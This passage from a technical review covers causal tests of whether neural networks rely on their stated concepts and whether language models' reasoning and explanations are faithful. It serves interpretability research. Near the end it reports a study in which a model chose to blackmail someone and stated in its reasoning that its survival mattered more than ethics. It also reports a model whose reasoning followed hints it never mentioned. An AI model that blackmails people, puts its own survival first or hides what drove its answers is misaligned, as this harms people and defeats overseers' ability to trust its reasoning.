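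The obvious response is to change several concepts together. A computer can quickly test the 6,216 pairs that 112 concepts form, but there are 227,920 triples, and the number keeps growing for larger groups. It takes fewer tests to switch off all the suspected concepts and then switch each one back on by itself. In the alarm example, smoking or lung damage alone sets off the alarm, but age does not. However, if the alarm required both smoking and lung damage, neither would set it off alone, so this check would miss them and only the removal test would show that they matter.

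Joint tests don't settle what to call the cause. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl defined *actual causation*, which concerns what caused a particular outcome in a particular case. Their 2005 version allows the test to change other variables first, provided that the outcome persists while the supposed cause stays in place. In the alarm example, the doctor may first set the lungs to healthy. The alarm stays on because the patient smokes, and it stops once the doctor removes smoking too. Smoking is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is lung damage. Age is not a cause, because changing it doesn't stop the alarm, whichever permitted changes the doctor makes first.

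Halpern's simplified 2015 definition lets the test hold other variables only at the values they actually had. A set of facts is a cause if changing all of them would change the outcome and changing only some of them would not. Smoking and lung damage no longer qualify separately, but together they form a cause, and each is part of it. The two versions use the word "cause" differently here, but both show that the two concepts matter and age doesn't, which the single-change test missed.

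For a label predictor with no links between its concepts, applying the 2015 definition means searching for sets of concepts that can flip the output when changed together, but not when only some of them are changed. Each such set is a cause. A counterfactual explanation with the fewest possible changes is always one of these sets, but there may be others.

Holding variables at their actual values matters when concepts are linked. For example, an alarm might have a backup that switches on only when a smoker's lungs look healthy. A patient smokes and has damaged lungs, so the backup is off and the damage sets off the alarm. If her doctor sets the lungs to healthy and lets the backup respond, the backup switches on and the alarm still goes off. If the doctor instead holds the backup at "off", its actual value, while setting the lungs to healthy, the alarm stops. The lung damage was the cause,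 although the alarm would have gone off without it.

### A common cause behind the concept and the outcome

A concept can influence the network's output without influencing the outcome that the network predicts. In the earlier example, half of the 100 patients worked with asbestos. Of these 50 workers, 40 smoke, compared with 10 of the other 50 patients. A disease occurs in 60% of the asbestos workers and 10% of the others, whether or not they smoke.

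Among the 50 smokers, 24 asbestos workers and one other patient have the disease, a rate of 50%. Among the 50 non-smokers, six asbestos workers and four other patients have it, a rate of 20%. A label predictor that receives only smoking will learn to output 0.50 for smokers and 0.20 for non-smokers, so changing S from 1 to 0 lowers its output by 0.30. This correctly describes how smoking affects the network's output, but smoking has no effect on the patients in this example.

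If the hospital has recorded asbestos exposure, it can correct the estimate by *backdoor adjustment*, which compares smokers and non-smokers within each exposure group and then averages over the groups:

P(disease | do(S = s)) = Σₐ P(disease | S = s, asbestos = a) × P(asbestos = a).

This gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35 for both smokers and non-smokers, so the estimated effect is zero. Adding asbestos to the network as a concept would have a similar result, since smoking no longer helps to predict the disease once exposure is known.

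A common cause may be as complicated as a full work history. *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that, in linear models, adjusting for a short summary of it is enough. The summary can keep either what influences the supposed cause or what influences the outcome, and the second gives more precise estimates. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes how hard it is to adjust for a common cause that is unobserved.

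Bahadori and Heckerman address a different kind of unobserved common cause. In their model, the context of a photograph affects both the picture and the annotator's concept labels. One photograph shows a cormorant in greenish light, and the annotator marked its back and upper tail as definitely green. The species' average scores for these two attributes are only 0.12 and 0.07. An encoder trained on such labels may learn to detect the light.

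Their remedy replaces each bird's concept labels with its species' averages before the encoder learns from them. If context is independent of species, it averages out. For the cormorant, the corrected encoder gave 0.11 and 0.16. The network's top five guesses included the right species for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%.

The averages also remove real differences between birds of the same species, much as the majority labels described every black tern as black-bellied. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the corrected concepts are never complete, because the image may contain other information that predicts the label.

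The method can't remove the effect of asbestos because asbestos influences the outcome, which breaks the independence assumption. Averaging by outcome would preserve the misleading pattern, in which 25 of the 35 patients with the disease smoke (71%), compared with 25 of the 65 without it (38%).

An expert who recognises a misleading concept can have it removed. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), a user might mark "beach" and "grass" as irrelevant to a bird's species. The method then adds the network's own scores for those concepts to the training images as extra labels, as a first step towards removing the concepts' influence. This suits cases where the expert knows the true effect is zero, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to find out how large the effect of smoking is.

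A causal graph such as De Felice and colleagues' specifies which concepts may influence which, but the network still learns the strength of each influence from the data. If nobody recorded asbestos exposure, the learned strength of an arrow from smoking to the disease would include the effect of asbestos. Changing concepts can't reveal this mistake, because the network would respond the same way if smoking really did cause the disease.

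## How can one show that the stated concepts drive the output?

Suppose the lung network outputs "smoker: yes, damaged lungs: yes, over sixty: no" and a risk of 0.82. An auditor wants to know how much of that 0.82 comes from the listed concepts, and from which ones. Changing one concept for one patient answers only a small part of that question. Two methods combine many such changes to test the whole network. *Mediation analysis* divides an effect among the paths it takes, and *causal abstraction* compares the network with a small causal model that someone has written down.

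### Dividing an effect among the concepts

The total effect of smoking on the output includes a direct effect and an *indirect effect*, which passes through mediators such as lung damage. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, define the indirect effect by keeping the cause fixed and setting the mediators to the values they would have if the cause had changed. In their example of a network that predicts income, socioeconomic status should have no direct effect on the prediction, but it may have an indirect one through education and job role.

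In the lung example, we keep the patient a smoker but give her the lungs of a non-smoker, which are damaged with a probability of 0.2. The expected risk falls from 0.82 to 0.22, an indirect effect of 0.59. The direct effect was 0.09. The two effects sum to 0.68, more than the total effect of 0.63, because smoking matters less to the output once the lungs are healthy. They add up exactly to the total only if they don't interact, or if we measure the second after making the first change.

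To audit a concept model, we instead treat the input as the cause, the concepts as the mediators and the output as the outcome. The direct effect is the part of the input's effect that bypasses the concepts, for example through a side channel, and the indirect effect is divided among the concepts.

For two patients under sixty, a smoker with damaged lungs and a non-smoker with healthy ones, the outputs are 0.818 and 0.047, a difference of 0.770. If we switch the smoking value first, smoking accounts for 0.087 of the difference and the lungs for 0.684. If we switch the lungs first, they account for 0.742 and smoking for 0.028. Averaged over both orders, smoking accounts for 7% of the difference and the lungs for 93%. A concept's average contribution over all orders is called its *Shapley value*, and the Shapley values of all the concepts always add up to the total difference.

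### A network built for this test

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses mediation analysis both to train a network and to evaluate it. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) leaves an existing network unchanged and trains two new parts on top of its last internal layer.

The first part is a concept encoder that outputs a vector, or *slot*, for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show how the concept appears in the given input. The second part is a label predictor that computes the output from a weighted sum of the slots. A slot of length zero adds nothing to the sum, although setting a slot to zero slightly changes the weights on the others. By design, the input can affect the output only through the slots, so its direct effect is zero.

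Training penalises three things besides the usual errors on concepts and output. Let h(0) be the output when every slot is zero, and let aⱼ be the change from h(0) when slot j alone takes its computed value.

- *Sufficiency*: h(0) plus the sum of aⱼ over all concepts labelled present should equal the correct output.
- *Independence*: the sum of aⱼ over all concepts should equal the change from h(0) to the network's actual output.
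- *Necessity*: if a concept is labelled absent, replacing its slot with one that shows it as present should not change the output. A generative model, fitted to the encoder's own slots, supplies the replacement.

An optional fourth term, the independence term, prevents the output from depending on only one of the concepts present. For the smoker with damaged lungs, h(0) is 0.047, smoking alone adds 0.028 and lung damage alone adds 0.684, for a total of 0.760. The lung network's output is 0.818, so the term would penalise the gap of 0.058.

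Rountree and colleagues measure the result with a separate estimator that swaps slots between real inputs. In their main task, an aircraft follows another one, and the concepts come in two pairs: "lead pursuit" (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft) or "lag pursuit" (it points behind), and "climb" or "dive". One concept of each pair is always present. The estimator takes two groups of inputs whose labels differ in one pair, such as lead pursuit with climb and lead pursuit with dive. It draws similar inputs from both groups, replaces the slots from the first group with those from the second, one after another, and records how much each replacement changes the output. It replaces the climb and dive slots together, because an aircraft can't do both. Averaging these changes over all replacement orders gives the Shapley values.

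The table shows the share of the measured effect that comes from concepts labelled present, with 95% intervals over ten training runs. CW-Net is an earlier wrapper by Kenny and colleagues that uses one number per concept. For the aircraft, the two accuracies are for the pursuit and climb–dive pairs.

| Task | Network | Concept accuracy | Share from present concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | CCW-Net | 95.7%, 99.3% | 94.5% ± 2.2 |
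| Aircraft control | CCW-Net without the extra losses | comparable | 88.1% ± 4.3 |
| Aircraft control | CW-Net | 91.2%, 98.2% | 50.0% ± 6.2 |
| Driving game | CCW-Net | 92.6% | 89.8% ± 2.5 |
| Driving game | CCW-Net without the extra losses | 92.4% | 87.5% ± 4.9 |
| Driving game | CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1% ± 1.6 |
| Bird species | CCW-Net without the extra losses | 99.6% | 91.3% ± 0.3 |
| Bird species | Standard bottleneck | 97.7% | 41.6% ± 0.6 |

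CW-Net predicts the aircraft concepts nearly as well as CCW-Net, but only about half of the concepts' effect on its output comes from those that are present. Two of the four concepts are always present, so the same split would be expected if the labels made no difference. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network relies on the concepts it reports. Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture, and the extra losses add about six percentage points on the aircraft and two in the driving game.

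In the driving game, the advantage came with a much larger error in imitating the original driver (0.0419, against 0.0015 for CW-Net), though Rountree and colleagues say they watched both networks complete the task. The shares of individual concepts are also much less certain than the totals. For lead pursuit with climb, "lead pursuit" accounted for 62.8% and "climb" for 32.0%, each with an interval of about ±16 percentage points.

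### What the shares measure

The estimator scores each aircraft slot only in comparisons where the slot's own label stays the same. When "climb" changes to "dive", it scores the lead and lag slots and leaves out the pair that changed. The 94.5% therefore shows that slots labelled absent change little while something else changes, which is useful to know. It doesn't measure the share of the aircraft's commands that the present concepts produce, and the estimator also credits a slot labelled present for changing when its own concept hasn't.

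A slot's value may legitimately move while its label stays the same, if a pilot flies lead pursuit differently in a climb and in a dive. The movement may also mean that the "lead pursuit" slot carries information about climbing, which would be leakage, yet the share would count it as a success. A network with concept values of exactly 0 and 1 would have no share by this measure, because slots with unchanged labels wouldn't move. In the driving game only one concept is present at a time, so the estimator has to score that concept by the change in its own label, which means the aircraft and driving percentages measure different things.

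For the birds, Rountree and colleagues use a third measure. They set each of the 112 concepts to absent in turn and calculate its share of all the resulting changes in the output. If a concept is already absent, this only removes what is left of its computed value, for instance by changing 0.03 to 0. CCW-Net is trained to push absent slots towards zero, so its high score partly results from that training. In the standard bottleneck, the leftover values and the encoder's mistakes can add up over many absent concepts. Only about 7 concepts are present in an average image, but they account for 41.6% of the bottleneck's total effect, far above the 6% that an even spread would give. Each present concept accounts for about 6%, roughly ten times the 0.6% for each absent one. CCW-Net's concept accuracies are also inflated, because its underlying network had already been trained on about 80% of the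 test images.

The absence of a feature can also explain an output. For a young non-smoker with healthy lungs, every concept is absent, and the lung network outputs a risk of 0.05. "Because her lungs are healthy" is a correct causal explanation, since lung damage would raise the risk to 0.73. Setting her concepts to absent one by one would change nothing, so this test would not count her healthy lungs as a reason.

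The necessity loss creates a related problem for "what if" questions. For a smoker with healthy lungs, the lung network outputs 0.08, and switching on lung damage raises this to 0.82. The necessity loss penalises this rise because lung damage is labelled absent. If a doctor switched on lung damage to see what the risk would be with damaged lungs, the output of a network that satisfied the loss perfectly would not change. In practice the loss has a small weight, and the independence loss has the opposite effect, since in an additive network a concept adds the same amount whatever else is present. The reported shares don't show which loss had the stronger effect.

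Additivity has its own cost. Suppose an alarm should go off only if a patient smokes *and* has damaged lungs. Neither concept does anything alone, so their separate contributions sum to 0, while the correct output is 1. If either is enough, as in the earlier example of overdetermination, the contributions sum to 2. The sufficiency and independence losses penalise both networks, even if smoking and lung damage really do combine in this way. Removing these two losses on the aircraft task lowered the share from 97.3% to 93.3%, so a designer who expects such combinations could do without them. (These figures, and those on label noise below, come from a version with a wider encoder.)

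A direct effect of zero means that everything passes through the slots, but not that each slot contains the concept it is named after. Rountree and colleagues tested this by adding a *placebo*, an extra concept that should be irrelevant to the task. Without the extra losses, the placebo carried 98.2% of the effect, and with them it still carried 28.2%. The error on the aircraft's commands and the accuracy on the real concepts hardly changed, so neither would have revealed the problem.

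Wrong labels have a similar effect. When 10% of the concept labels were wrong, the share of the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on the pursuit pair fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. This is probably because with such labels the best length for an absent concept's slot is about 0.1 instead of 0, and a short vector can still carry information. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to effects inside the wrapper. The wrapper has its own label predictor, so its shares don't describe the original network.

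### Checking a network against a written causal model

Shares measure how much each concept contributes, but not whether the concepts combine as described in the explanation. From "The alarm goes off if the patient smokes and has damaged lungs", we can predict the output for every combination of the two concepts and check each prediction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats this approach and mediation analysis as two strands of research on interventions inside neural networks.

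*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains how the check works. An experimenter first writes the explanation as a small causal model and specifies an *alignment*, which states which network units stand for each variable. An *interchange intervention* then uses two inputs, the source and the base. The network processes the source, and the experimenter copies the state of the units aligned with one variable. The network then processes the base with those units set to the copied state. The experimenter makes the same replacement in the causal model and compares its output with the network's.

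If the network and the causal model agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The percentage of cases in which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Copying a state also avoids having to choose a number for "smoker", because the number comes from an actual patient.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. Let the statements be that a patient smokes (S) and has damaged lungs (L), each 1 or 0. The network has two units,

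unit 1 = 0.45S + 0.05L and unit 2 = 0.05S + 0.5L,

and the alarm goes off if their sum is greater than 1.

| Smoker | Damaged lungs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | on |
| yes | no | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | off |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | off |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |

The alarm is right for all four patients. If we use the non-smoker with damaged lungs as the base and copy in unit 1 from the smoker with healthy lungs, the result according to the causal model is a smoker with damaged lungs, so the alarm should go off. But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, and the alarm stays off. Each unit contains a little information about the other concept, and the network needs that information to get the sum above 1. No patient produces this pair of values, so testing more patients without swapping units would never reveal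 the fault.

Four patients give 16 ordered pairs, and two units give 32 swaps. Six of these swaps fail, so accuracy is 81.25%. This average does not show where the failures occur. Swaps that involve the patient with neither condition always succeed, but among the other three patients, half of the swaps between different people fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs within which every swap succeeds, so that an auditor can see where an explanation holds.

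### Training a network to pass

Geiger and colleagues also use swaps for training, which is possible because a computer can calculate how the result of a swap depends on the network's weights. The training error is the difference between the network's output and the causal model's output after the same swap. If this error is zero for every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. In the alarm example, one training step on one failing swap makes all 32 swaps succeed.

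Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three larger tasks. In one of them, the network receives four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. A digit from 0 to 3 points to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The causal model identifies the four digits and then uses the top-left one to select the answer. Geiger and colleagues report that training on swaps gave better results than two alternatives on all three tasks, both on new kinds of input and in interchange accuracy. One alternative trained the network to predict the intermediate variables as well, and the other gave it additional examples generated from the causal model.

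Predicting the intermediate variables is close to what an ordinary concept bottleneck model does. Its concept labels train the units to have the right values, but independent and sequential training don't test how the label predictor handles a mixture of two patients. Training on swaps does, and its objective includes the response to a deliberately changed concept, so it is better suited to "what if" questions than training on corrections. It also requires a correct causal model, since the network learns to behave like whatever model the designer has written.

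The alarm example also shows that a perfect score doesn't mean each unit contains only its own concept. After the training step, unit 1 still contains 0.05L and unit 2 still contains 0.05S. Each unit's weight on its own concept has increased and the threshold has dropped, so the leftover information no longer decides whether the alarm goes off. This is good enough for a yes-or-no alarm, but if the same network reported a risk between 0 and 1, changing a patient's smoking value could still alter the result through what unit 1 contains about her lungs.

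### Doubts about what passing proves

Interchange interventions copy only states that real inputs produce, so *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats success in them as a weaker result than a full abstraction, which covers arbitrary settings of the units. Success therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will respond as expected when a doctor types in a value that no patient has produced.

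The test also depends on the alignment between the network and the causal model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the two can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each variable sits. In a concept bottleneck model, the designer assigns one unit or slot to each concept before training. In an ordinary network, researchers have to search for each variable's location, and most of the recent doubts concern this search.

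*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, the usual search method. A concept may be spread over many units, so the method learns new coordinates for the network's activity such that swapping the values of a few coordinates between inputs has the effect the causal model predicts. Because the method trains the coordinates to produce this effect, the training itself may create the match with the causal model that the method is meant to detect.

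Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the coordinates can be any invertible function of the activity. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that the network solves the task. In their experiments, even networks that could not solve the task could be matched. They searched untrained language models with random weights for an algorithm that completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Interchange accuracy reached 100% on pairs not used in the search.

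An obvious remedy is to allow only simple coordinates, such as rotations, though these can mislead too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, saying that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But in *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues first tested a rule that English doesn't have, by which a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". A search slightly more flexible than a rotation found coordinates that seemed to implement this rule, because copying their values from a sentence about a woman made a plural verb more likely.

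The coordinates had combined two unrelated directions in the network's activity. One differs between sentences about men and women but doesn't affect the verb, and the other is the same in both kinds of sentence but does affect the verb. During a swap, the first supplies the information and the second changes the output, although the network itself never connects them.

A second test involved a more plausible explanation, that a language model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a one. Swapping the coordinates found for this variable could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Yet removing them reduced its accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model barely needed them, but not proof, because Sutter and colleagues note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. An auditor should therefore try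 removing a supposed concept as well as swapping it.

These results are less worrying for bottleneck models, because nobody has to search for the concepts and the label predictor receives nothing else as input. They matter more for methods that edit concepts in ordinary networks, such as the probe-based method of Laguna and colleagues. A probe might find a direction that predicts the concept, but moving the activations along it might change the output for an unrelated reason.

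### An order of checks

The order matters, because a failure early in the list makes later results hard to interpret.

1. *Write down the claim.* The auditor states which concepts should affect the output, in which direction and how they combine, before running any test. The claim has to specify whether it is about the label predictor, the whole model or the world.

2. *Look for other paths.* She finds inputs with the same reported concepts and compares their outputs. If two patients are both listed as smokers with damaged lungs but have very different risks, something besides the reported values is at work, either a side channel or a difference such as 0.90 and 0.99.

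3. *Check what each unit detects.* She uses edited inputs, or cases in which concepts that usually occur together come apart, such as smokers with healthy lungs.

4. *Add a placebo.* She gives the network an additional concept with random labels and as much room as a real one, and trains it several times. The share that the placebo carries shows how much "effect" a meaningless concept can have in this design. If a real concept carries no more than that, its share is poor evidence that its meaning matters. The placebo results for CCW-Net suggest doing this before relying on any other share.

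5. *Change the concepts.* She changes each concept alone, then several together, and then switches them back on one at a time, since one may stand in for another. She includes changes from absent to present, which the CCW-Net shares overlook. Where possible, she copies the new values from real inputs.

6. *Compare the network with the written claim.* She runs interchange interventions and looks at which pairs fail as well as the average. If someone had to search for a concept's location, she also removes what the search found and checks whether the network still works without it.

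7. *Try to separate rival explanations.* In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, networks learned from coloured digits whose ink colour went with their size. They made no errors on new images of the same kind, but disagreed with labels based on shape for 26% of the images in which one digit had been edited. The procedure proposed there starts with a list of candidate explanations, repeatedly picks an edit on which they disagree, and discards those that the network's response contradicts. It stops when no permitted edit can separate the ones that remain, which took 13.6 edits per image on average.

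8. *Keep some random changes for the end.* The procedure in the seventh check gives a guarantee only if the correct explanation is on the list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some of the guarantees were worthless and nothing in the procedure revealed it. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these cases, so even an auditor who runs them would miss nearly a third.

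## Do these tests work on language models?

The tests so far apply to concepts that are units in a network, which an auditor can find and overwrite. A language model can also give its reasons in ordinary sentences. Suppose a model reads a patient's file, answers "high risk" and names smoking and lung damage as the reasons. Where these reasons appear in the computation determines what a test can show about them.

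| Where the reasons appear | Paths of influence | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| In a layer of named concepts | file → concepts → answer, often also file → unnamed units → answer | A concept's value |
| In reasoning text written before the answer | file → reasoning → answer, and file → answer | A step of the reasoning |
| In an explanation written after the answer | file → answer → explanation, and file → explanation | The file |

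A concept layer is a mediator by design. Reasoning text can be a mediator too, because the model processes it when writing the answer. But the model also processes the file then, so the file can determine the answer directly, without the reasoning having any effect. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, so rewriting the explanation wouldn't change the answer. The tester therefore changes the file instead and checks whether the explanation names the change when the answer depends on it.

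### A concept layer that writes text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a text classifier and a text generator with such a layer. For the classifier, ChatGPT listed concepts for each class, and a program scored each training text on how close its meaning was to each concept. They then set a text's score to zero for any concept listed under a different class. This correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above an ordinary network's 97.8%.

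The correction uses the final label, which affects what the units learn. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its target is zero for every positive review, even one that complains about the price. When Sun and colleagues removed this concept from the classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model rated 79% of those reviews as strongly implying overpricing. The unit affects the output, but it may have detected something else in the other 21%.

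The text generator is based on Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A few concepts aren't enough to determine the next word, so the generator also has a side channel of unnamed units. Sun and colleagues try to keep information about the concepts out of these units. They train a small classifier to recognise the concept from the units, while adjusting the units until the classifier does no better than chance.

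To test the generator, the researchers set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, had the generator write text without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept.

| Texts | Number of concepts | Matches, with the extra training | Matches, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
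| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The two versions differed by less than half a percentage point in how accurately they recognised concepts in existing text, so recognition accuracy again does not show the difference in control.

In a chatbot from the same work, two units detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two separate units make the reply harmless or toxic. Steering the reply with the second pair succeeded 91% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the chatbot's reply depends on it having recognised a harmful request.

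### Thirty-three thousand concepts

Setting a unit to 100 may give it a value that ordinary text never produces. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) rules out such tests with a condition called *validity*, which requires the model's training to have covered the kind of change the test makes. Changes to a concept should use values within the range observed for it or values sampled in training.

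The condition also applies to the input. A tester can replace a word with a blank to find out how much the word matters, but most language models have never learned what a blank means. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built, is a *diffusion language model*. It was trained to fill in randomly hidden words, so it has processed text with missing words many times.

Madsen and colleagues also needed concept labels for the training text. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Another model then labelled the rest of the text.

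Just before the final layer, Steerling splits its internal state h into three parts,

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a sum of vectors for the named concepts, each weighted by the concept's estimated probability. The term u is a similar sum for concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, the score for each possible next word is the sum of contributions from k, u and ε, and the contribution of any named concept can be calculated exactly.

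This exactness is less informative than it seems, because ε is whatever remains of h after subtracting k and u. The three parts would add up to h even if the concept values were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large remainder would make the breakdown practically meaningless. During training, they therefore drop the remainder at random and sometimes replace the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. These replacements also train the model on concept values supplied from outside, though only correct ones.

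In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together supply 87.6% of the contributions, measured by size. This figure doesn't show how much of the output a user could explain with the named concepts. For example, if the named concepts contribute 0.5 for one word, the unnamed ones 3 and the remainder 0.5, the concepts' share is 3.5 ÷ 4 = 87.5%, but the named ones supply only 12.5%.

To steer the model, the user adds a concept's vector to the internal state at several earlier layers, rather than changing the concept's value in k. This can alter all three parts, so even if the text changes as intended, that doesn't confirm the contribution the breakdown assigned to the concept. The training steps above also don't include such additions, so steering may not meet the validity condition.

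Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, so Madsen and colleagues added a step that lowers only the scores of words associated with the concept.

The results on scale are encouraging. The concept layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to about 4% in one with 8 billion. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models, four measures of interpretability improved as training computation grew, including how accurately the model recognized concepts and the concepts' share of the output. But none of the four measures checks whether changing a concept changes the text in the right way.

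### Changing a step of the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the obvious experiment is to edit the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short, removed steps and inserted mistakes to see whether answers depended on it. Building on this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, take a question that a model answered correctly, change one step of its reasoning, delete everything after that step and have the model continue. If the final answer is now wrong, they count the error as carried through.

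The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Questions | Accuracy before any edits | Errors carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the written steps. Jia and Mu had changed numbers or operators in the mathematics problems but statements in the other questions, so they also tried the missing combinations. Errors in statements carried through to the answer in 6.5% of the school mathematics cases, and wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of the cases from a harder arithmetic task.

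Jia and Mu's conclusion that difficulty matters far more than the type of edit fits the school problems, where both types had little effect. But on the harder arithmetic, wrong numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases and errors in statements in at most about 24%, so the type of edit matters a good deal when the model depends on its written steps.

A correct answer after an edit is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have used the text, noticing the mistake and correcting it. When Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, it classified between 4.0% and 89.2% as "ignored", depending on the instructions. In contrast, two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether an error had carried through.

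Deleting the later steps lets the change propagate, so this experiment measures the step's total effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes tests that change one step and keep all the others, which is closer to measuring a direct effect. The change made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases. The proposed explanation is that the steps are redundant. If so, this is another case of overdetermination.

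### Sentences the model could have written

An edit can also fail because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs, and all three kinds had effects close to zero.

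The researchers then had the model write many next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail. Even the model's own sentences had little effect when they came from another run, so a realistic sentence also has to fit what came before. Part of the larger effect may come from extra content, such as when a sentence that expresses doubt also proposes another plan.

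A model may also repeat an idea after someone deletes it, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival mattered more than ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. A reader might have taken self-preservation for the motive because it appeared in the reasoning.

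Reasoning can also pass on the influence of something it never mentions. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions for which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

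This is a mediation experiment because, once the hint is removed from the prompt, it can affect the answer only through the reasoning. The reasoning text helped produce the answer, but a reader would not have learned about the hint from it. Editing the steps can show that they affect the answer, but not that they mention everything that influenced them.

### Explanations written after the answer

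Matton and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written after the answer by changing one concept in the question at a time. This fits what a doctor would ask, since the explanation should mention smoking if changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" changes the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that single changes can miss combinations of concepts. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to questions about breast cancer, it also produced medically inconsistent descriptions of patients.

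They chose real records instead. For each record, they looked for others that differed in at most two features, such as a heart patient's age and blood pressure. A predictor, itself a language model, received the first record and the tested model's answer, and had to predict the answer for the second record. It did this once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

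(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

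Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women changed places, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

The scores are evidence that explanations contain useful information, but not that every stated reason is a cause. An explanation could help a predictor by showing that a case was borderline, without naming the feature that decided it. Mayne and colleagues also randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some explanations could have influenced the answers. The main conclusion was the same when they used the models' reasoning text instead of explanations.

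### Training models to name the cause

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned such a test into a training goal. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report because he wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead say that he wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation would then mention "secretly".

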